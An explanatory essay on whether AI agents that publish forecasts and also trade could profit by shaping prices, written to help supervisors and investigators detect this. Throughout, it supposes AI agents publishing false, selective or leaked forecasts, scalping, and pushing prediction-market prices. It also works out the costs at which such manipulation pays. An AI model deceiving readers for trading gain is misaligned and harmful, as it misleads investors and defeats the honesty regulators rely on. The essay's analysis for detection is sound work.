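# Could AI agents profit by strategically shaping the forecasts that others trade on?

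## AI agents that both publish forecasts and trade

An AI forecaster is a program that estimates how likely an event is, such as a central bank cutting interest rates next month, or the value of a quantity, such as a company's revenue for the quarter. A trading agent is a program that buys and sells in a market. One program can do both jobs, or one owner can run a separate program for each. In either case, the owner gains when other people trade on the forecast and move the price in favor of the owner's position, whether or not the forecast is honest.

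Human analysts, fund managers and newsletter writers have long faced the same temptation, but AI systems can act on it faster and more often. They can research a question in minutes, publish an answer and place a bet, possibly without anyone checking any of the three steps. A supervisor, an exchange or the agent's developer may have to judge whether the agent's published forecasts match the ones it trades on.

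### How a forecast reaches a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the central bank cuts rates at its next meeting, and nothing otherwise. Contracts like this trade on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket. If the contract costs 40 cents, traders read the price as a 40% chance of a cut.

A respected forecaster now publishes 60%. A reader who had also thought 40% will probably move only part of the way toward 60%. If the reader gives the new forecast a quarter of the weight and their old view three quarters, their estimate becomes 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45%. A 40-cent contract then looks five cents underpriced, so the reader buys. Other readers do the same, and their buying raises the price until it is close to 45 cents and the contract no longer looks underpriced.

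Any step in this process can fail. Readers may ignore the forecast, or believe it and have no money to bet. If they do buy, better-informed traders may sell to them just as fast, so the price hardly moves. If the price does move, it could also influence trades outside the prediction market. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* describes interest-rate probabilities and job-creation numbers as a huge input to hedge funds' trading, so those funds could respond to a shift in this one contract.

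Forecasts also affect company shares, though slightly less directly. Before a company reports its results, data firms publish a consensus estimate, the average of what analysts predict. Roberts (2026) explains in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* that investors bid the share up if the result beats the consensus and mark it down sharply if it falls short. Roberts had the startup Samaya supply AI forecasts for 50 large companies at least a day before each one reported. For Verizon, Samaya forecast revenue of $34.52 billion, below the consensus of $34.77 billion, and the actual figure was $34.31 billion. Anyone who had seen and trusted Samaya's forecast had a reason to sell Verizon shares before the announcement.

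The forecaster's position, meaning what it holds or has bet on, determines which price moves bring it profit. A forecaster with 10,000 of the rate-cut contracts gains $100 for every cent the price rises. How far the price moves depends on price impact, the change caused by a given amount of buying or selling. If an order for 1,000 contracts raises the price from 40 to 41 cents, its price impact is one cent.

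A forecaster's private estimate is the probability or price it believes, which may differ from the one it publishes. For a program, the most useful definition of this belief is the number it uses to decide what to buy. If an agent publishes 60% but sizes its bets as if the chance were 42%, its private estimate is 42%.

People who move prices dishonestly do it in two main ways. Information-based manipulation means spreading false or misleading statements, such as an invented takeover rumour. A familiar example is the pump-and-dump, in which the owner of a little-traded share talks it up online and sells to the people who believed the talk. Trade-based manipulation uses only orders or trades meant to mislead, such as a burst of buying in a quiet market that others mistake for buying by someone with inside knowledge.

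An LLM trading agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads information and decides on or places trades. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) discusses a test in which researchers at Tsinghua University had a range of models run simulated portfolios of Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to 10 April 2026. The researchers removed identifying information about the companies, because a model that has read old news about a share in effect knows how it went on to perform. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% and Kimi lost 24.2%, while the CSI 300 share index returned 36.9%. Klement still thinks AI is some way from being useful at picking stocks, and the gap between those two models is at least a reason not to treat all AI traders as alike.

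Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to favour the actions that earn the most reward. A program rewarded for profit will tend to repeat whatever made money, and it earns the same reward whether a dollar came from a good prediction or from a reader's mistake. In one simulation, a trading agent learned to post messages as well as trade.

### False, selective, leaked and two-faced forecasts

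A forecast is misleading if it departs from the publisher's private estimate or deceives by omission, such as by leaving out an opposing trade. People easily confuse the different acts that fit this description, and they often group leaking with them, though leaking need not involve a misleading forecast. Each act leaves different evidence.

The simplest method is to publish a false forecast, meaning one that differs from the agent's private estimate, as when an agent calculates a probability of 42% but publishes 60%. An honest forecast can still be wrong. Samaya forecast earnings of $1.42 a share for the restaurant company Yum Brands, while analysts forecast $1.49 and the actual figure was $1.56. Nothing in Roberts's account suggests that this was more than an ordinary error. Samaya beat the analysts on 40 of 50 companies and lost to them on the other ten, and some of any forecaster's errors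 will happen to benefit whoever holds the shares. Exposing a false forecast therefore requires comparing the published number with the private estimate, because the outcome is only weak evidence.

An agent can also mislead readers by publishing only those honest forecasts that favor its positions. Suppose it owns shares in twenty companies and makes an honest earnings forecast for each, ten above the consensus and ten below, but publishes only the ten above. An investigator who checks each published forecast against the agent's private estimate will find that they match. The investigator also needs the unpublished forecasts to detect the selection.

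A publisher can also leak a forecast to chosen traders first, even if the forecast is honest and complete. If a few traders see a 60% forecast an hour before everyone else, they can buy at 40 cents from people who would have held out for more had they seen it too. This early access becomes a problem when the publisher lets the public think that everyone is getting the forecast at the same time. It is not suspicious in itself, because forecasting firms sell to paying clients, and Samaya's include banks and hedge funds.

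The hardest act to recognise is publishing a sincere forecast while trading the other way. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the agent publishes its true estimate of 55%. Readers overreact and push the price to 62 cents. The contract is now overpriced by the agent's own estimate, so it makes sense to sell. If the agent simply reacted to the price, it has an innocent explanation. If it published in order to cause the jump and planned all along to sell at the higher price, that is scalping, which means recommending a security while secretly planning to trade against the recommendation. The forecast, trades and profit can be identical in both cases. The difference is the agent's plan and whether readers knew of it. The sale may also have a more ordinary explanation. A bank, for example, might sell because it has reached its limit on how much of one company it may own.

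Investors routinely make honest arguments for positions they hold. A fund may buy a share, publish its reasons and disclose that it owns the share, which is often lawful. Readers can discount the argument for self-interest, and they may learn something from research that the fund did because it hoped to profit. Being an advocate is not a complete defence, as shown by the conviction of the short seller Andrew Left, who published commentary on shares he was trading. Still, sincere forecasters would usually hold positions that agree with their forecasts, so a compliance officer who flagged every such agreement would flag a good part of the investment industry.

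### What AI agents were doing in late 2026

AI agents' role as forecasters is well established. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes the usual design as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude combined with a program that guides it through a long research process and lets it hand parts of the work to copies of itself. The post reports a test of one such system, from the company FutureSearch, on whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and estimated the probability at 7%. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5 to 10%.

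These systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, that ranks humans and bots on the same questions. In July, according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on the site gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer round, but a bot called laertes won with 1,098.53 points, according to standings published by FutureSearch. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had identified laertes as a bot in August, when it was already leading. FutureSearch's own system scored 1,021.50, ahead of the third-placed human.

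A separate Metaculus comparison was closer to a draw. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from a 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so only a small group of bots came close to matching the experts. That group may grow soon, because Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ordinary models are only about six months behind the specialised ones.

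Firms such as Samaya and Preseen already sell this skill to people who trade. Preseen has pilots under way with some of the world's largest hedge funds, according to Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*. Agarwal led Preseen's first investment round and is not a neutral source, though the claim about pilots is fairly modest.

Evidence that AI forecasters trade for themselves is thinner and comes mostly from the people who profit. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, partly because a program can bet on hundreds of small markets a week, while a person can manage only a few. He did not expect to repeat it, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits and others with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. A second founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral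 portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling shares so that its returns do not depend on the overall market.

The public record comes close to showing that some of these firms published forecasts and traded at the same time, but does not establish it. Agarwal says the Kalshi winnings, roughly $1.9 million, came before Preseen was a company, so they do not show that it traded while selling forecasts. FutureSearch published AI forecasts for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, through a tool it no longer actively updates. Astral Codex Ten describes FutureSearch as claiming to beat the stock market. Neither account shows that FutureSearch held positions in those companies when it published, or suggests that any forecast was misleading.

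The same blog post says one reason to trust AI forecasters over prediction markets is that "AIs aren't after your money". That is a reasonable assumption when the system's owner earns only the $8 fee, but it isn't safe once the system or its owner has a bet on the question.

Large financial institutions are further from having agents that both publish forecasts and trade, though how much further is disputed. In July, Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reported that major US banks had moved past chatbots and were giving autonomous agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. Four months later, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found traders confident that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them employed for a while, though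 traders have an obvious stake in that answer. The two reports are compatible, because an agent can do plenty of work on a trading desk without choosing the trades.

Agents that both publish forecasts and trade seem more likely to appear first in prediction markets, though this expectation could be wrong. The Kalshi story suggests that one person with a small stake can run an agent there, and what people trade there is itself a forecast. The number of people who might act on a published probability is also growing. Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) describes brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges opening prediction markets to millions of existing retail customers, while major trading firms set up their own desks.

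These accounts document accuracy, paying clients and claimed profits. They do not describe a confirmed case of an AI agent deciding on its own to publish a misleading forecast to benefit its trading position. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that this has never happened, because outsiders see the published forecast and perhaps the trades, but rarely the agent's private estimate. Without that estimate, a deliberate falsehood is hard to tell from an ordinary error like one of Samaya's ten misses.

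## Working out whether a misleading forecast pays

An investigator may find that an agent's private estimate differs from the published forecast. A software fault could explain the difference, but the difference deserves more suspicion if the agent stood to make money from it. A short formula gives how much the agent stood to make, though some of its terms are hard to measure.

### The gain from one forecast

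The expected gain from a misleading forecast, compared with publishing the truth, is:

gain = Q × w × (f − v) − d × P − R

The forecaster holds Q shares, publishes a value of f per share, and privately estimates that value at v. Readers' trades close a fraction w of the gap between the current price and the forecast. The forecaster's costs depend on d, the chance that someone catches it; P, the penalty it would then pay; and R, the later income it loses because readers trust it less.

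The formula includes only what the lie adds. If the price starts at p, a truthful forecast moves it to p + w × (v − p) and a misleading one to p + w × (f − p). These prices differ by w × (f − v), whatever the starting price. A forecaster may also profit by buying an underpriced share and honestly explaining why it is underpriced, but the formula excludes that profit.

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster owns 50,000 shares that trade at $20, and privately thinks they are worth $20, but publishes an estimate of $23. Readers' trades move the price 10% of the way to the estimate, so it rises by 30 cents and the holding gains $15,000. If there is a 2% chance that a regulator catches the forecaster and fines it $500,000, the expected penalty is $10,000. The lie is then profitable only if the damage to the forecaster's reputation costs it less than the remaining $5,000.

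Small changes in the inputs can reverse this answer. A supervisor can read Q from account records and estimate w from how prices moved after the forecaster's earlier publications. But d is mostly guesswork, because undetected cases can't be counted. If d were 3%, the expected penalty would equal the $15,000, and lying would not pay even for a forecaster with no reputation to lose.

The formula also leaves out the cost of selling. The forecaster has to sell before readers learn the truth, while an honest owner can wait, and selling in a hurry pushes the price down. Suppose every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by a tenth of a cent. Selling 50,000 shares then lowers it by 5 cents, an average of 2.5 cents per share, for a total cost of $1,250. Selling ten times as many shares costs ten times as much per share, so the total cost rises a hundredfold while the gain from the forecast rises only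 tenfold. Before any penalty, profit peaks at 300,000 shares, where the lie adds $90,000 and selling costs $45,000. At 600,000 shares, the cost of selling equals the gain.

Very small positions don't pay either, because the expected penalty is $10,000 whatever the size of the holding. Even with no loss of reputation, the lie in this example makes money only for holdings between about 35,000 and 565,000 shares. (The sums below leave out the cost of selling to keep the numbers simple.)

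The cost of selling also explains why traders usually can't profit just by buying a share to push up its price and then selling it. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) repeats the economist Robert Jarrow's point that the selling tends to lower the price by as much as the buying raised it. A forecaster can avoid half of this problem because its readers' buying raises the price.

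### What a lie costs in trust

R is forgone income, so it appears in no account. It can still be estimated, because readers can see whether forecasts come true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much each hit or miss should change their trust.

Suppose readers are 90% sure that a forecaster is honest. An honest forecaster is right about the direction of the price 70% of the time. A liar publishes the opposite of what it believes, so it is right 30% of the time. The chance that the forecaster is honest and misses is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the chance that it is a liar and misses is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. After a miss, readers should therefore put the chance that it is honest at 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or 0.79. After a hit, they should put it at 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or 0.95, by the same method.

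Honest and misleading forecasts can each turn out right or wrong, so the trust an agent loses by lying is an average over both outcomes. Expected trust is 0.906 after an honest forecast and 0.842 after a misleading one, a difference of about 0.064.

To put a dollar value on the lost trust, suppose w rises and falls in proportion to trust, and each later forecast would earn $15,000 if trust stayed at 0.9. Losing 0.064 of trust then costs about $1,070 on each later forecast. Before these losses, lying earned $5,000 more than honesty. The losses total $4,280 over four later forecasts and $5,350 over five, so a forecaster that plans to publish at least five more does better by staying honest.

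The result depends heavily on how accurate an honest forecaster would be:

| Accuracy of an honest forecaster | Trust after a miss | Trust after a hit | Cost of the lie per later forecast | Later forecasts needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.88 | 0.92 | $60 | 83 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.95 | $1,070 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.99 | $6,500 | 1 |

When a forecaster is right only 55% of the time, readers expect so many misses that one more tells them almost nothing about whether it is honest. Short-term share prices are among the noisiest things people forecast, so reputation is probably a weak restraint on misleading forecasts of them.

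These calculations assume, for simplicity, that readers know how often honest and dishonest forecasters are right and apply Bayes' rule correctly. They also assume that trust changes only once, though in practice later correct forecasts would restore some of it, and that a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar today. They ignore the possibility that a regulator exposes the forecaster, which would presumably make trust collapse.

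The least realistic assumption may be that a dishonest forecaster lies every time. If readers think dishonest forecasters lie only half the time, they expect those forecasters to be right 50% of the time, so a miss is weaker evidence of dishonesty. At 70% accuracy, the cost of a lie then falls from $1,070 to about $550 per later forecast, and it takes ten later forecasts to deter a lie.

Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, reached the same conclusion about noise with a fuller model of a market. People with private information can distort their announcements to move prices, and they can do so repeatedly because even honest announcements are often wrong, so the public never fully learns whom to distrust. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes the dishonest adviser in that model as sometimes telling the truth to build up its reputation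 and sometimes lying to exploit it. A run of accurate forecasts therefore does little to clear a forecaster accused of lying about one large position, since a manipulator would want the same record.

### When readers know that the forecaster has an interest

The readers considered so far worry about the forecaster's honesty but don't know what it wants them to believe. If they know which way it wants to push them, they can correct for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the starting point for this problem. It models a well-informed sender who can send any message without penalty and wants the receiver to do something slightly different from what is best for the receiver.

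Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of a rate cut, which could be anything from 0 to 100%, and always wants readers to believe it is 12 points higher. If readers took its forecasts at face value, it would add 12 points to each. Readers who expected this would subtract 12, but then the forecaster would have a reason to add still more, so readers couldn't rely on its forecasts to work out the exact probability.

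A vague statement can be credible, and in this example the most informative one is whether the probability is above or below 26%. Readers then settle on the middle of the band they hear, which is 13% for "below" and 63% for "above". If the true probability is exactly 26%, the forecaster wants readers to believe 38%, which is halfway between 13% and 63%, so it has no preference between the two statements. It prefers "below" at any lower probability and "above" at any higher one, so it has no reason to lie about which band is correct.

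The closer the two sides' interests are, the more bands the forecaster can use. A bias of one point allows seven, while a bias of 25 points or more allows only one, which means its forecasts carry no information at all. (The original proof contained mistakes. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it and left the theorem unchanged.)

Readers in this model are right on average, so the forecaster can't mislead them systematically. The $15,000 gain in the share example therefore depends on readers not knowing about the 50,000 shares or underestimating how much they matter. This is the economic case for disclosing positions, because disclosure lowers w for the forecasts readers have most reason to doubt.

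Language models don't naturally play this game as the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight of them the sender's role and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. With a bias of one point, 99.5% of their reports were within a fifth of a point of that sum. They behaved almost the same whether they were told to maximise their own payoff or to be honest. The exaggeration gained them nothing, because the program playing the receiver had learned from earlier messages to subtract it.

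That last result may be too reassuring. The receiver learned to correct for a constant bias, using messages for which it also had the true answer. Readers of a real forecast may not know that the forecaster has a position, which can change from day to day. The models could also do better when prompted. When told how many bands the theory allows, the reasoning models stated a correct band in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other models almost never did.

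Vagueness also hurts the forecaster. With a bias of 12 points, it would do better on average if readers learned the true probability. The model penalizes it by the squared distance from the outcome it wants, and its average penalty is 0.050 with two bands but 0.014 with the truth. It can't get the lower penalty because readers know it would exaggerate if they believed its numbers.

*Manipulation and Information Acquisition* (Barbosa, 2008) applies this idea to a trader who takes a position, makes an announcement and then closes the position at the new price. If investors have no other information and believe the trader, the price depends entirely on the announcement. The trader would then always announce whatever suited its position, so investors ignore it. If investors have their own research, a false announcement will often conflict with it and move the price less. This gives the trader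 a reason to tell the truth more often, and investors a reason to listen. Occasional penalties for manipulation have the same effect.

Barbosa therefore concludes that a manipulator should prefer well-informed investors and active regulators, because both make its announcements more believable. The exception is when regulators punish a poor forecasting record instead of looking for evidence of manipulation. An honest forecaster may then decide that publishing isn't worth the risk. Barbosa points to a 2003 settlement in which ten large investment banks agreed to separate their research from their banking business. Two studies found that conflicts of interest fell afterwards, but analysts' recommendations also became less informative.

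Barbosa also finds that a possibly dishonest announcement makes prices more accurate than no announcement. This result depends on every investor understanding the manipulator's incentives, and retail customers new to prediction markets may not understand them.

An honest forecaster can also be pushed into lying to avoid seeming biased. In Morris's model, readers think an adviser may be biased towards one answer, so giving that answer damages the adviser's reputation even if it proves correct. Using the earlier numbers, suppose readers are 90% sure that the adviser is honest, an honest adviser is right 70% of the time, and a biased one always says "up". After an "up" forecast, readers' confidence that the adviser is honest falls to 73% if the price goes down and to 86% if it goes up. After a "down" forecast, they are certain that the adviser is honest, because a biased one never says "down".

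An honest adviser who privately expects a rise may say "down" to keep readers' trust for later. Morris shows that if the adviser cares enough about its future influence, its forecasts stop conveying any information. An investigator therefore can't treat a gap between an agent's private estimate and its published forecast as proof that the agent was trying to profit from its position. For example, an agent whose developer has penalised it for appearing to promote its own holdings might understate good news about them, which would mislead readers in the direction that loses the agent money.

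### Rumours, leaks and trading twice

A forecaster can also profit from its influence without publishing anything false. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) describes an informed investor who has too little money to fully exploit what she knows. She buys shares and spreads an imprecise tip. Her followers buy too, but the tip doesn't tell them how good the news is, so they sometimes push the price above what the shares are worth. She knows when this has happened and sells to profit a second time. Her followers also make money on average, at the expense of people who trade without information, such as those who need cash.

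Her second trade resembles that of the agent that honestly publishes 55% and then sells at 62 cents. Van Bommel's model suggests that such an investor can always profit from rumours. Gelsomini (2024), in *On the Profitability of Rumors*, reworked the model and found that she often can't. Suppose a share's true value is equally likely to be anywhere from $2 below the current price to $2 above it. If everyone knew that a bullish rumour came from someone informed, the price would rise by $1, the average gain when the share is worth more than its current price. If only one rumour in ten comes from someone informed, the price rises by 10 cents.

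The investor has to pay trading costs on the shares she buys, and then on twice as many when she sells, because she both gets rid of her holding and bets on a fall. The rumour is profitable only if trading each share costs less than two-thirds of the price rise, or 6.7 cents in this example. If half of all rumours were informed, the price would rise by 50 cents and she could pay up to 33 cents a share without losing money.

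Rumours also fail to pay if nearly all the plausible values of the share are close to its current price, because the price then has little room to overshoot. They also fail if the share is certain to be worth either much more or much less than its current price, as with a small company waiting for the result of its only drug trial. A rumour then moves the price only part of the way towards the share's true value, so the price doesn't overshoot. Gelsomini's results suggest that an investigator should be more doubtful of a supposed rumour scheme when trading is expensive or the market is already full of unreliable tips.

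Anonymous tipsters can have selfish reasons to be honest too. According to HEC Paris' *Why Investors Trade Unverified Rumors*, a surprisingly large fraction of takeover rumours come true. An investor who has good news about a company but can't wait for the share price to reflect it has a reason to share the news, because doing so makes the price rise sooner. The rumours are more often right when the target's institutional owners appear to be short-term investors.

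A trader who receives leaked news can also trade on it twice. In Brunnermeier's *Information Leakage and Market Efficiency* (2005), a trader gets an early, imprecise hint about a company announcement. Suppose the hint suggests that the news will add $2 to the share's value, so the trader buys heavily, but the news turns out to be worth only $1. Other investors can't tell what caused the earlier price rise. Some of it could have come from people who knew other good things about the company, so these investors leave the price too high. The trader knows that its own mistaken buying caused part of the rise, and sells.

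The trader still has an advantage after the public announcement because the hint was inaccurate, but in Brunnermeier's simulations it makes most of its profit before the announcement. Its trading makes prices more informative in the short run and less informative in the long run. If an agent gives forecasts to selected clients early, the most revealing trades are therefore likely to be purchases before publication followed by a partial sale, though such a sale can have an ordinary explanation.

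A trader may be able to mislead others without publishing a forecast. Allen and Gale's *Stock-Price Manipulation* (1992) showed that someone with no information can profit just by buying and selling, as long as other investors think the trader might be informed. If an AI system has a strong forecasting record and others can recognise its orders, those orders may influence them much as a published forecast would.

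### Forecasts that make themselves true

The payoff formula assumes that the forecast changes a company's share price without affecting the company itself. That assumption fails when managers, lenders or governments act on the share price.

Goldstein and Guembel describe how a trader can profit when a company's managers rely on its share price to make decisions. A speculator sells the company's shares short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Further selling pushes the price down. The managers know that investors sometimes have information they lack, so they take the fall as a sign that a planned investment is bad and cancel it. If the investment was good, cancelling it makes the company worth less, and the speculator buys the shares back at a lower price.

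This speculator has no inside knowledge and profits partly by causing the mistake. The strategy works best when the investment is only moderately attractive to begin with, its outcome is very uncertain, and the managers expect to learn something useful from the market. A low share price could also harm the company by making it harder to raise money.

The same strategy doesn't work for a speculator who owns the shares. Driving up the price might persuade managers to make an investment they should have rejected, but this would lower the value of the company and of the speculator's own holding. Short positions held before a gloomy forecast therefore deserve particular attention when the company is about to make a large decision.

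The model is about selling shares rather than publishing forecasts, but a trusted forecast could plausibly have the same effect. Suppose a company is worth $20 a share, including $3 from a factory it plans to build. An agent that is short 50,000 shares publishes a pessimistic forecast, and the company cancels the factory. The shares are then really worth $17, and the agent can gain up to $150,000. This is ten times the gain in the earlier example, and the agent doesn't have to hurry to buy back the shares, because the price will not recover when readers learn more.

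Often the company's response will hurt the short seller instead. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) give the example of Coca-Cola's attempt to buy Quaker Oats in November 2000. After news of the talks, Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% one day and 2% the next. The board rejected the deal, possibly because of that reaction, and the shares rose 8% the following day. Investors who had sold short because they thought the deal was bad lost money, perhaps because the board came to agree with them.

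The two papers are consistent. Managers who respond to justified pessimism avoid a mistake, which makes the company more valuable and hurts the short seller. If the pessimism is false, they give up something worthwhile, and the short seller gains. A pessimist whose forecasts managers read can therefore earn more from being wrong than from being right. Governments can also upset the plan. Edmans and colleagues note that low share or bond prices may trigger a bailout, so a forecast of collapse could prompt a rescue that prevents the collapse.

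A self-fulfilling forecast also distorts the evidence readers use to judge the agent. Once the factory is cancelled, the forecast looks accurate, so readers who apply Bayes' rule trust the agent more. With the earlier numbers, trust rises to 0.95 when it should have fallen. Camara argues in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* that an expert's prediction often affects how much the public later learns about the outcome, so the expert can make the prediction harder to check. If everyone follows advice not to build a factory, nobody finds out whether it would have made money.

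Comparing the published forecast with the agent's private estimate may not expose the scheme either. If an agent publishes $17 because it expects its own forecast to bring the value down to $17, it has, strictly speaking, published what it believes. The investigator also has to find out what the agent would have estimated if it had published nothing. If that estimate is $20, the $17 forecast included the effect of publishing it, and the agent misled readers by not telling them so.

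### What changes when the forecaster is an AI

The formula is the same for a program as for a person, but several of its terms may have very different values. R matters only to a forecaster that has to keep using the same name. A person usually wants to keep their one professional reputation, while a program's operator can publish under many names and abandon any of them.

However, a forecaster with a new name has less influence. If readers are only 50% sure that the forecaster is honest, and w again falls in proportion to trust, the lie about the 50,000 shares earns about $8,300 instead of $15,000, which is less than the expected penalty of $10,000. The lie is profitable only if the new name is also harder to trace. A 1% chance of detection, for example, would reduce the expected penalty to $5,000.

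A program can also earn trust for a name quickly. At 70% accuracy, a forecaster needs three more hits than misses to raise trust from 50% to above 90%, which takes seven or eight forecasts on average. At 55% accuracy, it needs eleven more hits than misses, which takes about 110 forecasts on average. A human analyst might take years to publish that many, but a program that covers hundreds of small markets a week could do it in a few days.

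A good record is much weaker evidence if the operator could have discarded bad ones. If an operator publishes three coin-flip forecasts under each of eight names, on average one name will have all three right. Readers who started at 50% and saw only that record would be 93% sure the forecaster was honest. An investigator therefore needs to know every name an operator has used, including those abandoned after a few misses.

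When text is easy to generate, misleading forecasts are easier to publish, but each one may be less profitable. Gelsomini argues that large amounts of unreliable material online make rumours less valuable, and that traders who see conflicting rumours may not act at all. If AI systems multiply the number of baseless forecasts, anonymous ones should attract less attention. This would favour forecasters with verified identities and long records, and make their lies more profitable. Verification has limits, since a hacker can publish under someone else's name.

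If twenty copies of the same model publish under one brand and each plans five more forecasts, a single lie puts the income from 100 forecasts at risk. At $1,070 each, R is about $107,000, far more than the lie's $5,000 margin. A well-known AI company might therefore have more to lose from one dishonest forecast than any human analyst does.

That protection depends on readers knowing that the copies are related. If they don't, they may treat twenty matching forecasts as twenty independent opinions and move the price much further than one forecast would justify. They could also lower their trust too much after a failure, because twenty copies that all miss the same question have probably made one error, not twenty.

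The most important difference may be that a regulator fines the company or person operating the agent, while the agent's training reward may include only its trading profit. Suppose the damage to the operator's reputation is $8,000. The lie then earns $15,000 but costs $18,000 in expected penalties and reputational damage, leaving the operator $3,000 worse off. An agent rewarded on the day's profit is still credited with the full $15,000. So even if an investigator shows that a misleading forecast was bad business for the operator, the agent could still have had a reason to publish it.

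## Checking markets whose prices are read as forecasts

A prediction market's price can itself be a misleading forecast. An agent that buys enough of a contract raises its price, so the event looks more likely to anyone who reads the price as a probability. This is trade-based manipulation, but it can deceive the same people a false forecast would.

The agent expects to lose money on these trades because it pays more for the contracts than it thinks they are worth, so it needs to recover the loss somewhere else. It might hold a second position that gains when the first price moves, such as one in the same contract on another exchange. Or it might want to influence someone who looks at the price before making a decision.

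### What it costs to move the price

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and sets its price by a formula. A common choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, set out how it pays traders. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ ends up with:

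- b × ln(p′ ÷ p) if the event happens
- b × ln((1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p)) if it doesn't

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative result is a loss. The liquidity parameter, b, is a dollar amount that the market's operator chooses. Doubling b doubles the cost of any price move.

Suppose b is $1,000, the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 50%. An agent that wants to raise the price to 80 cents has to buy 1,386 contracts for $916, or about 66 cents each. If the event happens, the contracts pay $1,386 and the agent makes $470. If it doesn't, the agent loses the $916. The expected loss is $223.

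Now suppose the agent also holds 10,000 of the same contracts on a second exchange, where traders close 10% of the gap between the two prices. The price there rises by three cents and the holding gains $300, which leaves the agent $77 ahead on average. With fewer than about 7,400 contracts on the second exchange, it would lose money overall. (As in the earlier payoff formula, penalties and lost trust would reduce the gain further.)

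Small distortions return much more per dollar spent than large ones. Moving the price to 55 cents costs $5 on average and adds $50 to the second holding. Moving it to 90 cents costs $511 and adds only $400. A supervisor who looks only for large price jumps could therefore miss the most profitable distortions.

In the example so far, nobody has traded the price back. Whoever moves it from 80 cents to 50 can expect to earn the $223 that the agent expects to lose, and pushing it up again would cost the agent another $223 on average. Five pushes would cost about $1,100. The total depends partly on how long the agent needs the price to stay wrong. It might need only a few minutes to sell a second holding, but it could need weeks to influence a committee.

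Influencing a decision can also be worth far more to a trader than a second holding. Suppose a company will replace a supplier if the market price implies less than a 50% chance of on-time delivery. The true probability is 70%, and the price is 70 cents. A rival supplier could push the price down to 45 cents at an expected cost of $127, perhaps to win a $50,000 order. If the market refunds all bets when the company switches suppliers, a rival whose manipulation succeeds also gets its money back.

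Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers instead of relying on this formula, so the cost of moving their prices depends on how many offers other traders have made. But a manipulator still has to overpay, and someone else can profit by correcting the price.

### When honest trading pays best

An agent with no outside interest does best under the logarithmic rule by trading on its true belief. If the price is 50 cents and the agent believes the probability is 60%, it expects to earn $20 by moving the price to 60 cents. It would expect to earn $15 if it stopped at 55 cents, and to lose $2 if it exaggerated and moved the price to 70 cents.

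This result assumes that the agent cares about its average profit, not risk, and that nothing else depends on the trade. Ghoneim and Williamson show that it also needs three conditions: traders must report in a fixed order, each must trade only once and have no other way to influence the rest, and each must assume that learning from others won't reduce its own expected profit. Real markets rarely come close, since people can trade repeatedly and post on social media between trades. Ghoneim and Williamson also designed markets that keep traders honest without these conditions, but the operator must risk losing more money.

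An agent that can trade repeatedly has a reason to mislead other traders even if it has no second position. Suppose it knows that the true probability is 50% and pushes the price to 60 cents, at an expected cost of $20. If other traders mistake this for news and push the price up to 70 cents, the agent can move it back to 50 cents and expect to earn $87 on that trade.

Sometimes an agent would do better to say nothing. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, imagines an expert and the public trying to work out a number from clues. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who has one of each can average them to get the exact number. The expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert shares the first clue, the public has a 50% chance of working out the number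 on Monday. If the expert stays silent, he has a 75% chance of being able to announce the number on Tuesday and collect the reward.

Ban proposes paying less for later predictions, which makes forecasting honestly and without delay the best choice for traders unless their information is perfectly correlated. Without such a rule, an agent that delays its forecast may just be responding to how the market pays, so the delay isn't good evidence of a hidden position.

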